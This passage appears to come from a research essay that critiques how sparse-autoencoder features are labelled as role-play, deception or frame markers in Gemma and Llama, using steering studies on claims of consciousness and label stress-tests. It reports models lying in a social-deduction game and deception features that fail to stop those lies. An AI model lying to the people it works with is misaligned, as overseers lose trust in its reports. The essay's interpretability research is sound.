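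Danilov and colleagues suggest that Immersive Simulation Mode may amplify Gemma's tendency to express distress. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) documents this tendency in the larger Gemma 3 27B, which expressed strong negative emotion in over 70% of eight-turn conversations, compared with under 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. But the timing doesn't match well. The 27B model's average frustration score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, whereas feature 133 in the 4B model was active from the start and stayed level. The feature could contribute to an emotional style without explaining why frustration builds up.

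### Performing, or only sounding like it

The unprompted activity can be read in two ways. The first is that the model has slipped into performing. Gemma has no spectacles to adjust, but a user who objected to the line on those grounds would be missing the point. By Searle's test of what counts as a mistake, the line is pretence, even though the user never wrote "You are an oracle". An "I" in such a reply may then belong to a character that the Assistant has begun to play.

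Llama offers the best support for this reading because its feature is active for plain roles as well as flamboyant ones, which makes a rise in the feature harder to explain by style alone. It is also possible that the feature was responding correctly to a role that the simulated user had created, without announcing it, by treating the model for several turns as if it had a body. In that case, 101460 would be a better frame marker, and "drift" would be a misleading word for what happened.

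The other reading is that only the wording has changed. A person can comfort a friend in dramatic language and mean all of it. Feature 133 fits this reading better than Llama's feature does, because it activates weakly for the plain-spoken teacher but does activate on some ordinary reassurance. If it detects expressive speech, its activity on an emotional message is weak evidence about whether the Assistant means what it says.

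*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives some reason to expect that both kinds of change can occur. It compared the group of directions that represent a persona across several subjects with the group that represents style. About 82% of the persona group lay outside the style group, so a persona is more than a way of writing. But the overlap, 0.182, was over 100 times what random directions would give, so a measurement of persona will also pick up some style.

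Testing whether the model treats its own claims as true could help separate the two readings. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) had models adopt personas such as a conspiracy theorist and found that many existing detectors failed to flag the resulting falsehoods. It also introduced a probe that separates true from false statements under role-play. A researcher could apply this probe to the replies in which feature 133 fires without a role. If Gemma is performing, some claims, such as the one about the spectacles, should register as false. If it is speaking sincerely in a literary style, its factual claims should mostly register as true. The probe wouldn't settle how to interpret "I am afraid", because nobody can check whether that claim is true.

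The study by Danilov and colleagues omits the settings that would test the features most directly. The most important is (f), a sincere claim in literary style, which should activate a register detector but not a frame marker. Gemma's reply to the envious user is close to this setting, since Gemma was talking about itself with no role assigned, but nobody knows whether the reply was sincere. The study also omits (d), where the Assistant quotes a line in a factual report. Feature 133 follows character speech so closely that a theatrical quotation might activate it even in an otherwise sober report.

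They also never compared the same sentence with and without a frame. Gemma wrote different replies in each setting even when the user's message was identical, so feature activity on those replies reflects their wording as well as the role. Asking the model for the same sentence in both settings may not work, because a frame can change what a model writes about itself. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) asked a small chat model, OLMo 2, for its own diary, and it described a typical human day. When the model was asked to write as a *fictional* AI, 12 of 25 entries had content suited to an AI. Researchers would therefore have to write "I am afraid of being switched off" into the reply themselves, with and without the instruction to play a ship's computer, and measure the features on those words. They should also keep the markers around each turn unchanged, since Šekrst found that removing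 them altered the model's account of itself more than any rewording of the question.

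## Steering deception and role-play features during claims of experience

Researchers might be able to tell whether a model is pretending when it makes a claim such as "I am afraid", even if they cannot check the claim itself. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) tried this with claims of consciousness in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*. They turned features for deception and role-play up and down while Llama 3.3 70B answered a question about its own experience. Llama said it was conscious far more often when the features were turned down. They suggest that Llama may be playing a part when it denies having experiences, rather than when it claims to have them.

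### A prompt about focusing on focus

The study first tested seven models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. The researchers gave each model a prompt describing a "self-referential feedback loop" and told it to "focus on any focus itself" and to feed its output back into its input. After the model replied, they asked what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was at that point. Another language model judged whether the answer reported a subjective experience.

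The experiment had three controls. In one, the model wrote a history of the Roman Empire, building on its own earlier output. In another, it generated ideas about consciousness. In the third, it received the question with no preparation.

Six of the seven models reported an experience in 66 to 100% of 50 trials after the self-referential prompt, and in at most 2% after any control. The exception, Claude 4 Opus, reported an experience every time after the self-referential prompt, but also every time with no preparation and 82% of the time after the Roman history. After generating ideas about consciousness, it reported one only 22% of the time. Berg and colleagues think that explicitly mentioning consciousness triggers disclaimers the model learned in training.

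The self-referential prompt differs from the controls in more than self-reference. It tells the model to follow the instructions precisely and to avoid "abstract, third-person explanations", a rule with no equivalent in the controls. A standard disclaimer about what language models are would arguably break that rule. The judge also counted a minimal description of a state as a report, so a model that was still describing its focus as instructed could be counted as reporting experience.

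### Six features, turned up and down

For the feature experiment, the researchers used the Goodfire SAE on Llama 3.3 70B. They gave Llama the self-referential prompt, let it reply, then asked, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" and told it to answer honestly, directly and authentically. They steered one feature at a time, at strengths from −0.6 to +0.6, and collected ten answers at each setting. On a web page about the study, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) give the numbers behind their graphs. The table shows the percentage of answers that claimed consciousness.

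| Feature's label | −0.6 | No steering | +0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters pretending or feigning behavior | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| Maintaining deception or cover stories through careful actions | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona | 100 | 30 | 10 |
| Tactical deception and misdirection methods | 70 | 30 | 10 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 60 | 30 | 10 |
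| Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| Average | 85 | 30 | 10 |

They then combined two to four randomly chosen deception-related features in each trial, either suppressing them all (strengths between −0.6 and −0.4) or amplifying them all (between +0.4 and +0.6). Llama claimed consciousness in 96% of 50 trials with the features suppressed and 16% of 50 trials with them amplified. A typical answer under suppression was "Yes. I am here. Now." Answers under amplification included "I am not aware. I am executing code."

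The unsteered rate of 30% probably comes from a single set of ten answers, since it is identical for all six features. With three claims in ten, the true rate could be from about 7 to 65%. Even the top of that range is well below 96%, so suppression clearly raises the rate of claims. It is less clear that amplification lowers it, because 16% is within the range for unsteered Llama. The combined test had no unsteered trials of its own. Neither test had a control with random features, so the study can't show how much of the effect depends on choosing features for deception and role-play.

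### Why the denials might be the performance

If Llama's claims to be conscious are role-play to suit a user who seems to want a conscious machine, then role-play features should help produce those claims. Amplifying the features should make the claims more frequent, and suppressing them should make the claims less frequent. Berg and colleagues found the opposite, and they conclude that, "taken at face value", Llama may be role-playing its denials.

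If they are right, the six features behave like reversed commitment markers, and suppressing them leaves the answer that the model stands behind.

The researchers support this with results from TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions invite common misconceptions. Llama's answers were truthful 44% of the time with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified. Suppression produced more truthful answers in 28 of the 29 categories that allowed a comparison. The researchers take this as a sign that the features track honesty in general, including the model's honesty about itself.

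The researchers also asked GPT, Claude and Gemini models to describe their current state in five adjectives. The models' answers were more alike after the self-referential prompt (an average similarity of 0.657) than after the controls (0.587 to 0.628). The researchers argue that role-play should have led separately trained models to invent different stories. The similarity is weak evidence against role-play, because frequent adjectives included "focused", "present", "self-referential" and "disciplined", and the prompt contains all four words or close relatives of them.

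The steering result is much harder to dismiss. It counts against the idea that Llama needs these features to play a conscious machine. But the argument also requires that amplifying a feature labelled "role-play" makes Llama play roles, and judging by the answers, amplifying it may do something else.

### Pretending, or talking about pretence

When the last feature in the table was amplified to +0.6, none of Llama's ten answers claimed consciousness, and the published examples of amplified answers discuss code, algorithms and programs. These results don't fit the feature's label, which is about concealing an artificial nature and implies that amplifying the feature should make Llama hide that it is a machine. The feature may respond to any discussion of an AI's artificial nature, so that amplifying it brings up the subject.

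The other features could work in a similar way. With features amplified, Llama called itself "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness" and called its words "a fabrication". These answers are about pretence. A model steered towards the topic of faking will probably say that its consciousness is fake when asked whether it is real. That would produce the fall in claims even if none of the features measures sincerity.

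This explains amplification better than suppression. Berg and colleagues suppressed each feature by adding a negative multiple of its direction, whether or not the feature was active. A feature's activation in an SAE can't go below zero, so subtracting the direction of an inactive feature moves the model's activations into a range that the feature never represents. This might push Llama away from any talk of machines and pretence. Ablation, which switches a feature off, would leave inactive features alone, so it would be a better test of whether Llama normally uses these features when it answers.

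The study also doesn't report when the role-play features fire, which is simpler to measure than the effects of steering. If Llama's denials of being conscious are role-play, these features should be active when it makes them without steering. Danilov and colleagues reported when the immersion feature fires in a smaller Llama model.

Grouping deception with role-play is another problem, since either can occur without the other. The dose-response data allow a rough comparison. Averaged over the three strongest levels of suppression, Llama claimed consciousness in 90% of answers for the three features about pretending and role-play, and in 71% for the three about deception. With only ten answers per setting, I would not put much weight on the exact gap, but an account based on honesty would predict the higher rate for the deception features.

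The difference also matters for TruthfulQA, where the researchers again combined the features. The deception features could account for most of the false answers while the role-play features account for most of the claims of consciousness. If so, the two results wouldn't be evidence of a single mechanism for honesty.

The TruthfulQA result has no unsteered score either. Berg and colleagues write in their discussion that suppression "increased" factual accuracy, but they show only that it did better than amplification. If unsteered Llama scored 50%, both interventions would have lowered its accuracy.

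Amplification may also have been strong enough to damage Llama's answers in general. Amplifying two to four features by 0.4 to 0.6 each gives a combined strength of 0.8 to 2.4 if their directions are similar. In Goodfire's test on this model, the pirate feature alone caused many factual errors at a strength of 1. The judge also had no reference answer and had to label each answer "truthful" or "deceptive" from only the question and the answer. It might have labeled an answer "deceptive" because the answer was full of talk about deception.

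### Removing a denial that training put there

Developers often train chat models to deny being conscious. Suppressing the features might weaken this denial, leaving Llama to answer as the people in its pre-training text would, and people generally say they are conscious. Berg and colleagues give three replies to this explanation.

Their main reply is that steering had no effect after the control prompts. Llama never claimed an experience in 20 trials per control, whether they suppressed or amplified the features. They argue that if suppression removed a trained denial, Llama should have claimed experiences after the control prompts too.

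But an effect of the same size could be invisible in the controls. Going from 30% to 96% multiplies the odds of a claim by 56:

$$\frac{0.96/0.04}{0.30/0.70} = 56$$

If Llama claimed an experience once in 10,000 answers after a control prompt, multiplying those odds by 56 would raise the rate to about 0.6%. The 60 trials across the three controls would then have about a 71% chance of producing no claims. The self-referential prompt may matter mainly because it makes a "yes" likely enough for steering to change the answer.

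Another reply is that Llama produced little violent, toxic, sexual, political or self-harm content under suppression. Its average scores stayed between 1.00 and 1.35 on a scale from 1 to 5. Training also discourages such content, so Llama should have produced more of it if suppression cancelled safety training in general. Amplification raised the toxicity score to 2.05, so the features did have some effect. These results are decent evidence against a general loss of safety training, but weaker evidence about denials of consciousness, which developers can teach with separate examples.

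Šekrst found that the phrase "as an AI language model" doesn't occur in the Pile, an older pre-training dataset, and occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a newer one. It occurs roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion tokens in the much smaller set of conversations used to fine-tune OLMo 2. OLMo 2's denials of experience evidently come much more from these conversations than from web text. Llama's denials probably have the same origin, but Šekrst did not trace its training.

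Changing the prompt also easily shifts OLMo 2 away from denial, without steering any features. The question "Are you conscious?" produced 23 denials in 25 answers. Asking for one word with no hedging cut this to 15, with nine claims of consciousness. When the prompt told the model to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed consciousness 19 times. Berg and colleagues' request for an honest, direct and authentic answer may have a similar effect, which would help to explain why unsteered Llama sometimes said yes.

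A more specific test would ask about other minds. Šekrst describes work by Kim and colleagues (2026) in which safety training made models less willing to attribute minds to themselves, animals and natural objects. If suppressing the six features weakens that training, Llama should become more willing to say that a fish or a river has experiences. If suppressing them instead makes Llama more honest about itself, there's no obvious reason for its answers about fish or rivers to change.

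The last reply is that generating ideas about consciousness produced no claims of experience, so a learned association between self-reference and consciousness can't explain them. This is hard to reconcile with what the researchers say about Claude 4 Opus. If mentioning consciousness triggers trained disclaimers, the control may have produced no claims for that reason, since it also mentions consciousness.

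*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) tested 115 models in conversations where they answered a question about their preferences, chose a creative prompt, and then completed a survey about their experience. When a model denied having preferences or experience at the start, 52% of conversations with a consciousness-themed prompt ended in denial, compared with 63% of the others. Without an early denial, the figures were 10% and 16%. The models chose the prompts themselves, so the theme may reflect a weaker tendency to deny instead of causing it. The early answer predicted later denial much better than the theme did, as one would expect if denial is a fairly stable result of training.

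Berg and colleagues accept that they can't rule out some interference with trained behaviour. They say that settling the matter would require testing base models and comparing models with different fine-tuning.

### A simulation that nothing marks as one

They also concede that a model might simulate a report of experience without representing it as a simulation, by drawing on the first-person descriptions in its pre-training text. This possibility is a central problem for using features in this way, because nothing inside the model would distinguish the report from an ordinary answer, and so no role-play feature would need to fire.

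Šekrst thinks this is what happens. Some support comes from OLMo 2, which learned to write about machines that talk about themselves before it began to write as one. Šekrst gave the base model questions in five kinds of setting, and 74% of the sentences in which it spoke as an AI in the first person came from one of them, a story about a chatbot. At the last base checkpoint, such sentences were about 6% as common as third-person references to an AI. After post-training, they were almost twice as common.

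If a chat model carries a character's lines into its own answers like this, readers can't tell whether the lines are true from the absence of a frame marker. They can't tell from a commitment marker either, because a model can present a sentence as its own without having any state that the sentence describes. Šekrst applies this point to both trained claims and trained denials of consciousness.

This possibility weakens Berg and colleagues' argument from amplification, because claims that don't depend on role-play features need not become more frequent when steering amplifies those features. It doesn't explain why suppressing the features has such a large effect. The explanation for that would still have to be a trained denial, a change of subject, or some other effect of steering.

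### When steering makes a model say yes

One such effect is that steering can make a model more likely to agree with strange claims. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found this in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* while studying whether models notice steering. They told two large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, that a researcher would inject a "thought" on half of the trials. They then steered the models with directions for 821 ordinary concepts, such as bread or oceans, and asked whether the models detected anything.

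They also steered the models while asking 20 plain questions to check for a bias towards "yes", and found little sign of a general bias. Steered Qwen claimed to be human in 0.1% of trials and to have a physical form in 0.4%.

The results were different when the researchers asked odd questions in a set-up like the main experiment's. They told Qwen that they could give it the sensation of having hands, and would do so on half of the trials. With steering at one layer and strength, Qwen said it could feel its hands 29% of the time. In a similar set-up, steered Qwen said in 16.3% of coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Without steering, it always answered that question correctly.

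Berg and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. Steering did nothing after the control prompts but had a large effect after a prompt that prepares the model for an unusual state. Their controls therefore can't rule out a bias that appears only after certain kinds of prompt. Lederman and Mahowald found that even a prompt's length can matter. When a longer prompt asked the model about itself, reports of an injected thought became much rarer at early layers. This result led them to withdraw part of their earlier interpretation.

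A bias towards "yes" from *any* disturbance can't fully explain these results, though, because suppression and amplification disturb Llama by similar amounts, but only suppression produced more claims. The rates in Qwen are also far below 96%, and Lederman and Mahowald found that claims of detecting a thought were more common than the false claims at the layers they trusted most. The six directions, which have related subjects, could still all happen to make "no" more likely when added and "yes" more likely when subtracted. Asking Llama whether it has hands, using the same self-referential prompt and steering, would be a quick check.

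Another control would be to steer random features. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) collected 112 features that could change whether a model revealed a secret key, then compared the ten that occurred most often with 100 random groups of ten from the rest. To test Llama's claims of consciousness this way, the random groups would need to come from features unrelated to deception or role-play. If none of 100 such groups raised the rate of these claims from 30% to near 96%, the features labeled as deception or role-play would at least be unusual in their effect.

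### Lies that the same dictionary did not stop

If the features track honesty in general, suppressing them should also make Llama less likely to lie. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Secret Agenda*, using the Goodfire SAE on the same model. They wrote a game, loosely modelled on Secret Hitler, in which one player secretly leads the smaller faction and wins if the others elect them president. The model receives a transcript of five rounds and takes over as the secret leader in the sixth, when other players demand to know which side it is on. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them. All 38 models that the researchers tested lied at least once.

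The steering experiments used a version of the game about snails and slugs to avoid politics. They covered over 100 features, including some with labels about deception, dishonesty, scheming and identity. Llama, whose role was to lead the slugs, kept claiming to be a snail, even with a deception feature turned all the way down to −1. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop Llama from mentioning them.

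One of the features that failed, labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", is also in Berg and colleagues' list. Steering it at −0.6 raised claims of consciousness from 30% to 70%, but Llama still lied about being a snail when the feature was steered at −1 and at +1. If the feature controlled honesty in general, steering it should have affected the lie at least as much as the answer about consciousness, because the prompt gave Llama its role in the game and the lie was plain.

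There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three features together sometimes prevented the lie but made the answers much less coherent. Turning up a feature for articles and linking words in formal declarations produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies. Only one feature, labeled as people *falling for* deception, could make Llama lie on prompts where it had been truthful.

The failure of steering to stop the lies is weaker evidence than the number of features suggests. DeLeeuw and colleagues ran few trials and describe examples of steering without giving rates. The prompt told Llama to play ruthlessly to win, so it may have been so likely to lie that even a large change in the odds would not show. Berg and colleagues' controls have the same problem at the other end of the scale, where the behavior is very unlikely. It is also debatable whether bluffing in a game is dishonest.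 A player who says "I am a snail" is playing the game as intended, so a feature for real deception might not be involved.

Steering can change whether other models lie. Templeton and colleagues showed this by clamping features for secrecy and honesty in Claude 3 Sonnet. The problem may therefore be these particular features or their labels, rather than steering itself.

DeLeeuw and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they observed features without steering them. In a Gemma model, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were mostly inactive while the model lied in the game. Only a feature for secrecy fired reliably. The labels may describe text about deception, such as a news report on a fraud, which needn't activate the same features as the model's own lies.

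## Attempts to break a feature's label

An automatic label can name a behaviour when the feature actually responds to something that accompanies it. Text that activates the feature when the behaviour is absent can expose this error, and so can text that contains the behaviour but doesn't activate the feature.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, searched systematically for both. They tested features that seem to respond when a model works through a problem in writing, so applying their results to features for fiction or role-play is an inference. The problem is similar, though, because written-out reasoning has stock phrases just as role-play has stage directions.

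### Adding three words

Ma and colleagues found their candidates by contrast, as researchers often do for roles. They took 1,000 snippets of written-out reasoning and 1,000 of general web text, each up to 64 tokens long, and recorded every feature's highest activation on each snippet. They then kept the 100 features with the largest Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread within the groups:

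$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_1 - \bar{a}_2}{s}$$

A feature whose activation averages 30 on reasoning text and 20 on other text, with a standard deviation of 10, has a Cohen's d of 1. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

The researchers next found the tokens that most strongly activate each candidate feature and inserted a few of them into the non-reasoning snippets. The simplest versions put three tokens at the front, scattered them through the text, or replaced random words with them. Other versions used short phrases. If a feature responds to reasoning, adding "wait" to a non-reasoning passage shouldn't affect it much.

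Activation rose after the insertion in 45 to 90% of the candidates across the 14 main configurations, and in 43 to 96% across the other eight. Ma and colleagues give the first range for all 22 configurations, which combine different models, layers, text collections and ways of ranking features.

These percentages include small effects, and each feature's effect is the strongest from eight ways of inserting tokens. The share of candidates with large effects ranges from 1% in one Gemma-2-2B configuration to 66% in one Gemma 3 4B configuration. In one Gemma 3 12B configuration, inserting tokens raised the candidates' mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on real reasoning, so a few strong responses account for much of the match between the means.

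The insertion test shows that certain words are enough to activate a feature, but it doesn't show that the feature responds only to those words. A good coffee feature should activate when "coffee" is inserted into a tax form. Such activation is a problem only for labels that describe more than the presence of certain words, such as "reasoning" and "role-play".

### Searching for counterexamples

In the main configurations, Ma and colleagues examined 248 candidate features that hardly responded to inserted tokens. They gave Gemini 3 Pro the texts that activated each feature most and asked it to guess the pattern. Gemini then wrote non-reasoning texts that contained the pattern and paraphrased the reasoning to avoid it. A non-reasoning text counted against the feature if it activated the feature at more than half its maximum on the original reasoning. A paraphrase counted if the activation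 fell below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each.

Attempts to break the labels of 248 features succeeded in every case. One feature in Gemma 3 4B activates on first-person planning in the style of "First, I need to", including a plan for reviewing a novel, but not when the same content is paraphrased in the passive or the third person. Another activates on instructions for packing china, apparently because they deal with each item "separately".

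Some of these counterexamples are debatable. Planning a book review is arguably reasoning. A paraphrase of a subtraction problem kept the arithmetic but dropped the narrator's deliberation about which operation to use, so a feature for deliberation should have weakened. A language model also made the final judgement. Running the same search on features with undisputed labels, such as one for a particular city, would show how often the search rejects a good feature.

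The first-person examples are the most relevant to role-play. Several of the features whose labels were broken respond to "I" together with words such as "need" or "should". A feature that responds to this phrasing could easily be mistaken for one that tracks who "I" refers to, especially if a character and the Assistant talk differently.

### Why a dictionary may keep the cue

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this kind of mistake. Suppose that a model's activation during reasoning is

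$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word "wait". The vector g represents everything else about the reasoning, which varies from text to text and spreads over many directions. The sparsity penalty adds λ to the loss for each unit of activation. If all the directions are at right angles, the best code reduces the size of each coordinate by λ/2 and sets any coordinate smaller than λ/2 to zero.

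With a = b = 1, 100 directions for the varying part and λ = 0.6, the cue's coordinate shrinks from 1 to 0.7. The other coordinates are typically about 0.1 in size, and each stays nonzero only if its size exceeds 0.3. If they follow a bell curve, each has a 0.27% chance of doing so. On average, fewer than one of the 100 stays nonzero, although together they are as strong as the cue before shrinking.

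A real dictionary learns its directions, so it could learn one for a common type of reasoning that this model treats as scattered. Still, the argument might apply to role-play. A language model can play a dog, a teacher or a ship's computer in many styles, but stage directions look much the same in all of them. A dictionary might then have a clear feature for stage directions and none for playing a role, even if the language model represents both.

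### Coffee, coffins and a cup of poison

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) stress-tested Anthropic's claims about SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B, using the Llama Scope dictionaries, and found similar trouble with much simpler concepts. The basic results held up. A coffee feature in layer 18 fired on coffee in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it changed the drink the model named as its favourite from a margarita to coffee.

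Other labels did not match what their features fired on. A layer 29 feature labelled "references to coffee" also fired on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed the feature in a sentence about a funeral, Llama wrote about a casket instead. A feature labelled as drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", did not fire on the word "coffee" alone but did fire on "cup of poison". Another feature, whose label mentions climate change, was active on nearly 97% of tokens.

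Ronge and colleagues also tested whether labels distinguished five coffee features in layer 18 from one another. For each feature, they chose ten terms that fitted its label especially well, such as "WiFi" for café culture. If the labels were accurate, each feature should have been the most active of the five on its own terms, but only two were.

The features that Berg and colleagues steered in Llama 3.3 70B could have the same problem. Their labels include "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona" and "Characters pretending or feigning behavior", which sound like different things. Someone could write ten texts for each label and check whether the matching feature responds most. Without such a check, explaining a difference between two features by their labels is risky.

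Steering was sensitive to layer, strength and context. It worked best in the middle layers, while steering in early layers tended to produce chaotic text and steering in late layers had little effect. Amplifying a tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1 and to tennis only at strength 2. Amplifying a feature for coffee's effects on health produced mentions of coffee at strength 5 but hot tea at 6, and the grammar had started to break down by 8.

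The researchers say they selected these examples, so the examples don't show how common the failures are. The outputs are 70-token continuations with a fixed random seed, and a few of the odd changes, such as the one to soccer, could be due to chance. The examples still show why steering a role-play feature at one strength, in one layer, is weak evidence for its label.

### Form before meaning

Expressing the same content in several forms is a more direct way to separate wording from meaning. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a LessWrong analysis, did this with 241 matched sets of short texts, including mathematics written in symbols and in prose. It compared GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B on their "specialist" features, which respond strongly to one category of text.

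Texts with the same content but different forms mostly had different specialists. Their average overlap, measured by Jaccard similarity as in Murugan's work on personas, was 0.15 in GPT-2 and 0.18 in Gemma. Roughly a third of the pairs had no specialists in common. An earlier instalment also found that specialists in GPT-2 depended more on form than on content.

Across all the features together, however, two texts on the same topic in different forms had more similar patterns of activity than two texts on different topics. This was true in both models, but in Gemma only in the last of the four layers tested.

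The low overlap partly reflects how the features were selected, since a feature chosen because it sharply picks out one kind of text is likely to depend on something distinctive about that text's form. The specialist comparison also used only 19 pairs per model. But if role-play works like these topics, a single feature could respond to theatrical prose while the pattern across many features encodes that a role is being played.

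### Training the dictionary again

A feature can also depend on the random seed that sets the SAE's initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seed. With dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared between runs.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, got a more encouraging result with a smaller model. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2 and counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group almost never did. The 30% and 75% aren't directly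 comparable because the two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching methods.

The unstable features tended to respond to fragments of text. Their labels mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features. Removing them did little damage to the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to make up for their rarity.

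Together, however, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they weren't random noise. Similarly, one can describe any position on a map by its distance north and east or by its distance north-east and north-west, though no direction in one pair matches a direction in the other. Two dictionaries could likewise use different sets of directions to describe a region for role-play, and their features would then have different but plausible labels.

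Danilov and colleagues found immersion features in both Gemma and Llama, which suggests that the general contrast between the Assistant and immersed speech isn't specific to one dictionary. But a second dictionary for Gemma might not contain anything like feature 133. Training one on the same layer with a new seed would be a straightforward way to check.

### When labels and sets of features hold up

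Lamsiyah and colleagues rank the evidence for a feature's label by strength. A few passages on which the feature fires are weak evidence. Using the label to predict the feature's activity on new texts, including ones where it should stay silent, gives moderate evidence. Stronger evidence comes from testing the label against counterexamples designed to break it and from showing that the label doesn't fit similar features equally well.

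They add that a feature's label determines which changes the feature should survive. A feature for a grammatical construction should still fire when the vocabulary changes, but a feature for a particular word needn't. By that standard, a register detector passes if it stops firing on a plain-language paraphrase, while a frame marker fails.

Some labels reach the moderate level. The narrative features that Liu and colleagues selected held up on new passages, and their labels did better than guessing even though some of the features were punctuation features. But the researchers removed the features only in groups, so their evidence for a causal role applies to each group as a whole.

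Working with sets of features often gives clearer effects than working with single features. In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, suppressing a pair of features for secrets and for obscuring information made Qwen3-4B reveal a hidden word every time it would otherwise have withheld it. Other pairs from the same top ten features had this effect 46% of the time on average.

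A feature can have a clear effect and still be mislabeled. The prompts in that study told the model to keep the word hidden, so the "deception" features might equally represent discretion. Amplifying all ten also made the model reveal the word in half the cases where it would otherwise have withheld it, the opposite of what their labels suggest.

*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino) started from a feature that helps distinguish names a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model recognizes from names it doesn't, and tried to use it to control when the model declines to answer. Steering that feature had no effect. Ablating 200 features had a far larger effect than ablating random sets, but it increased invented answers rather than improving the model's choice of when to answer. For names the model recognized, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and correct ones fell from 8% to zero. A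 set of role-play features could similarly have a larger effect than random sets by changing something other than role-play.

### The same test for a role-play feature

The insertion and paraphrase tests could be adapted to role-play by putting the same short reply into two conversations. In the sincere version, the Assistant operates a real pump through a software tool, has just closed a valve, and reports this to an engineer. In the role version, a user has asked the Assistant to play the *Meridian*, a ship's computer, and there is no pump. The researcher writes the reply, so the model can't choose different words.

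The table shows what three kinds of feature should do. The first is a type of register detector that responds to the trappings of fiction, such as stage directions and quotation marks. The second detects the word "I".

| Version | Reply | Trappings detector | "I" detector | Frame marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | The rear pump failed. I closed the valve at 04:00. | silent | fires | silent |
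| Sincere, with insertions | (hums softly) The rear pump failed. I closed the valve marked "3" at 04:00. | fires | fires | silent |
| Role, with trappings | the same words as in the row above | fires | fires | fires |
| Role, stripped | the same words as in the first row | silent | fires | fires |
| Role, name for "I" | The rear pump failed. Meridian closed the valve at 04:00. | silent | silent | fires |
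| Role, paraphrased | The pump at the back has stopped, so I shut the valve at four this morning. | silent | fires | fires |

The size of each change matters more than whether it passes a threshold. Suppose a feature's activation is 0 on the sincere reply and 100 on the role with trappings. If adding the trappings to the sincere reply raises the activation to 80, and removing them from the role lowers it to 15, the feature mainly responds to the trappings. If the activations are instead 10 and 90, it mainly responds to the role.

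**Insertion.** Inserting a stage direction can itself start a role, since an Assistant that hums softly may already be performing. A second version should therefore only mention the direction, as in "Delete '(hums softly)' from line 2 of your script." If the feature fires on both versions, it is responding to the words. If it fires only on the first, it could be a frame marker that has picked up an implied role. The quotation marks around "3" don't cause this problem because they enclose a valve label, not speech.

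**Stripping.** A feature that stops activating when a role is stripped of its trappings isn't a general frame marker. The model may still represent the role through a separate feature for plain-spoken characters. Searching the dictionary for features that start activating when the trappings are removed would test that.

**Replacing "I".** This test replaces "I" with the speaker's name. The role instruction should say that the computer always refers to itself by name, because otherwise the new sentence could be read as narration about the ship. The researcher should make the same change in the sincere version, so that the Assistant reports its own action under its own name. If the feature's activation drops in both versions, the feature probably responds to the pronoun. If it drops only in the role-play version, the feature may track characters speaking in the first person rather than fictional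 framing in general.

**Paraphrase.** Trying enough paraphrases will probably turn up one that stops any given feature from activating, so it is better to write 20 in advance and report how many do. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has a language model rewrite a text to remove one feature, then measures how far that feature's activation falls and how much all the other active features change. The second measurement is useful because a paraphrase that changes every feature is weak evidence about any one label. The role instruction needs paraphrasing too, without words such as "role", "play" or "character".

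Features such as Llama 101460 fire before the reply begins, so for them all these changes have to go into an earlier turn.

A feature that passed every row could still be a reversed commitment marker, so the researcher would still need the tests with a sincere aside and an "if" sentence. If every feature failed, the researcher could train a simple classifier on all the features together, using theatrical roles and sincere replies with stage directions, and then test it on plain roles that were not in the training data. Success would suggest that the model represents the role in a way that no single feature captures.

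### What researchers have already tried

Danilov and colleagues came closest to this with dictionary features when they reworded the role and story instructions. But they applied the rewording filter only to features read between turns, not to those read on the words "I" and "you", which are most likely to depend on a way of speaking. They also didn't insert stage directions into sincere answers or remove them from a fixed in-role reply.

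Sofroniew and colleagues ran a test similar to the change of name, replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with other labels, but they were studying emotion vectors. DeLeeuw and colleagues found the second kind of failure in deception labels when several features with those labels did not activate while a model lied in a game.

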